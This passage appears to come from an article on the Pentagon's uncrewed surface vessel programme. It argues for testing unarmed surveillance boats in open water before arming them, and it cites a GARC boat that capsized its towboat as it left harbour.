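It makes sense to field unarmed surveillance boats early, in open water, and to test longer before sending boats into crowded harbours or arming them. The people running the Pentagon's drone programme seem to have reached a similar view. According to Manson, in mid-2025 they were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on a crewless vessel. Early fielding still needs firm rules for launching, towing and recovery, when people are closest to the boats. The GARC that capsized its towboat was unarmed and still leaving the harbour.
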